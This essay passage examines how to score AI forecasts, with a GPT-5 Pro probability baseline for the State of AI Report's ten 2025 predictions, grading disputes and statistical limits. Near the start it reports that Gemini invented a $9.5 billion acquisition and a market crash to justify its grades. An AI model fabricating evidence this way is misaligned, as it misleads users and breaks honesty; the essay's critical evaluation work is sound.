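In a much smaller test, described in *AI predictions 2025 report card*, dantaylorwatt asked three assistants to grade the same 16 forecasts about AI. ChatGPT gave an overall 6 out of 10, Claude 6.8 and Gemini 8. For the forecast that Microsoft or Amazon would buy a major AI start-up, ChatGPT gave 1, Claude 0 and Gemini 10. Gemini justified its 10 by inventing a $9.5 billion purchase by Microsoft of a company called Synapse AI. It also invented a market crash to justify a 9 for the forecast that the AI bubble would start to deflate. These were the assistants of late 2025, and newer models make fewer such errors, but the example is a good reason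 to open every source a model cites.

The overall grades were also unreliable because they didn't match the separate grades. Claude and the blogger both gave an overall grade of 6.8, but Claude's 16 separate grades average 6.4 and the blogger's average 6.1. A scorer should calculate the overall grade from the separate grades and never ask for an impression of it.

Models can also extract claims from long texts, but Luu found that ChatGPT misread some of Zitron's claims, and a model may miss others. A person can check the model's list by reading a random sample of the same posts. Suppose the model finds 60 claims in the sample, the person finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The model has found 80% of the person's claims. If it found the same share of all claims in the sample, the sample contains about 75 (60 / 0.8). The two lists together contain 70, so both missed about five. This estimate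 is too low if some claims are hard for both the model and the person to notice.

For now, several models should collect evidence and suggest a verdict on each claim. People should then decide every claim for which the suggested verdicts differ or are "partial", and check a random sample of the rest.

### Testing the baseline on ten forecasts

To judge how hard a prediction was, a scorer needs evidence from before the outcome. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* gave each claim in Kokotajlo's 2021 post 0 to 2 points for correctness. It also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Rating difficulty separately is a good idea, but the evaluator spent roughly an hour on the exercise, relied mostly on intuition and already knew the outcomes. Forecasting sites avoid this hindsight problem because they store dated probabilities.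 Metaculus could therefore compare its AI forecasts with a naive baseline, which they clearly beat.

The ten forecasts that Benaich's team published in October 2025 have a baseline of this kind. Soon after they appeared, a blogger asked GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, how likely each one was. The State of AI Report published its verdicts on them a year later.

| Forecast, shortened | GPT-5 Pro | Verdict |
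|---|---|---|
| AI agents handle over 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and agent advertising reaches $5 billion | 18% | Miss |
| A major AI lab returns to open models to win over the US administration | 22% | Hit |
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | 36% | Partial |
| An AI-driven cyberattack triggers the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security | 25% | Partial |
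| A game generated in real time is the year's most watched on Twitch | 14% | Miss |
| "AI neutrality" emerges as a foreign policy doctrine | 25% | Miss |
| A film made with AI wins major praise and sparks a backlash | 68% | Partial |
| A Chinese lab overtakes the US on a major leaderboard | 74% | Hit |
| Opposition to data centres sways certain 2026 elections | 23% | Partial |
| Trump issues an order banning state AI laws, and it is unconstitutional | 35% | Partial |

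The blogger reported GPT-5 Pro's estimate as 3.1 hits, but the ten probabilities add up to 3.4. The team got two, fewer than either figure, but the shortfall means little. Even if every probability were exactly right and the events were independent, the team would get two hits or fewer 26% of the time.

With half credit for partials, the team scored 4.5, which is 0.4 above the expected score of about 4.1. Comparing 4.5 with 3.4 would overstate the lead, because 3.4 is the expected number of full hits and excludes half points for partials. In the seven earlier lists, 8 of the 59 forecasts were partials, or about 1.4 in every ten. Adding half of that to 3.4 gives the expected score of about 4.1.

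The baseline depends on which model estimates the probabilities. The blogger also asked Anthropic's Sonnet, whose probabilities add up to 2.5 expected hits, which makes two hits an ordinary result.

Some of the verdicts are debatable too. The team scored the forecast about open models as a hit, citing releases by Poolside and Nvidia and a commitment by Reflection. A year earlier, the blogger had written that at most five labs counted as major and that xAI was the only realistic candidate. A grader who used that definition would score the forecast as a miss, leaving the team with one hit. If GPT-5 Pro's probabilities were right, the chance of one hit or fewer would be 7%.

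The forecasters gave no probabilities, so they have no Brier score. If we count partly fulfilled forecasts as not having happened, GPT-5 Pro scores 0.16, and the forecasters would score a much worse 0.41 if we treated each of their forecasts as 70% likely. But assuming 70% is unfair to a team that deliberately picks bold forecasts and expects to miss some.

### Three versions of one forecast

The forecast about Trump's order appears in at least three versions. The official one requires a Supreme Court ruling against the order. The blogger's version and the one in Manifold's prediction market *SOAI#10* include only "an unconstitutional executive order". The newsletter of Benaich's firm, Air Street Press (2025), shortened it to "Trump bans state AI laws".

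Despite the difference, the team probably did not add the reference to the Supreme Court later. *Summary of Current AI Status in 2025 and Predictions for 2026* (2025) is dated 12 October 2025, three days after the forecasts came out, and already mentions a possible Supreme Court ruling against the order. So the shorter versions are most likely paraphrases.

They still lead to different grades. Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025. According to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025), it empowers the Attorney General to sue states over their AI laws and brings back conditions on federal funding. It does not itself ban any state law, so the newsletter's version is arguably a miss. A lenient grader could call the market's version a hit, since Government Technology quotes Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, calling the order "unconstitutional". Traders on Manifold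 thought the team would probably be lenient, and the market stood at 82% after the signing. The market could settle only as yes or no, and its rules didn't cover a partial grade. The official version required a Supreme Court ruling, and the team had found none by October 2026.

The baseline also depends on how the prediction is worded. GPT-5 Pro's estimate of 35% is reasonable for an order that someone might call unconstitutional, but much too high for one that the Supreme Court strikes down within a year. Using 5% instead would lower the expected number of hits from 3.4 to 3.1.

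Some months before grading this forecast, the team wrote in State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* that a hit would need a Supreme Court ruling and that injunctions from lower courts would support a partial. If the lawsuits did not reach the Supreme Court in time, it wrote, "the miss is ours". In October the team awarded a partial, citing the order itself and not mentioning an injunction. By its own test this looks like a miss, which would reduce its score with half credit for partials to 4.0, just below the expected 4.1. Publishing the criteria in advance did not stop the team from departing from them, but it allows anyone to notice.

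### Costs and limits

The full protocol takes a lot of work. Suppose a study covers 20 speakers with 30 claims each. If it takes ten minutes to write the criteria for a claim and each of four graders needs ten minutes to judge it, the 600 claims will take 500 hours, not counting the time to find them. Sampling ten claims per speaker would cut this to about 167 hours, but it would widen the margin of error on a speaker's 60% hit rate from about 18 percentage points to about 30, assuming the claims are independent.

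However carefully a test is prepared, two graders can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether it captures what the speaker meant, as they did over driverless taxis with remote helpers. The scorer can report the total twice, counting the disputed claims first as hits and then as misses. A limited right of reply also helps. State of AI Report's *Predictions* invites anyone to audit or dispute its grades. A speaker should be able to correct a misquotation or supply missing context, and have the reply printed next to the verdict, but should not be able to change the test once the outcome is known.

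The most stubborn limit is the number of independent events. Like those in Kokotajlo's 2021 post, many claims about AI tend to succeed or fail together. If *n* claims have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent claims. With 30 claims and a correlation of 0.2, that is between four and five. To distinguish reliably between a forecaster who is right 60% of the time and a coin, a scorer needs roughly 150 independent claims. Few commentators have made that many with dates, and a few years of AI progress may not contain that many separate surprises to predict.
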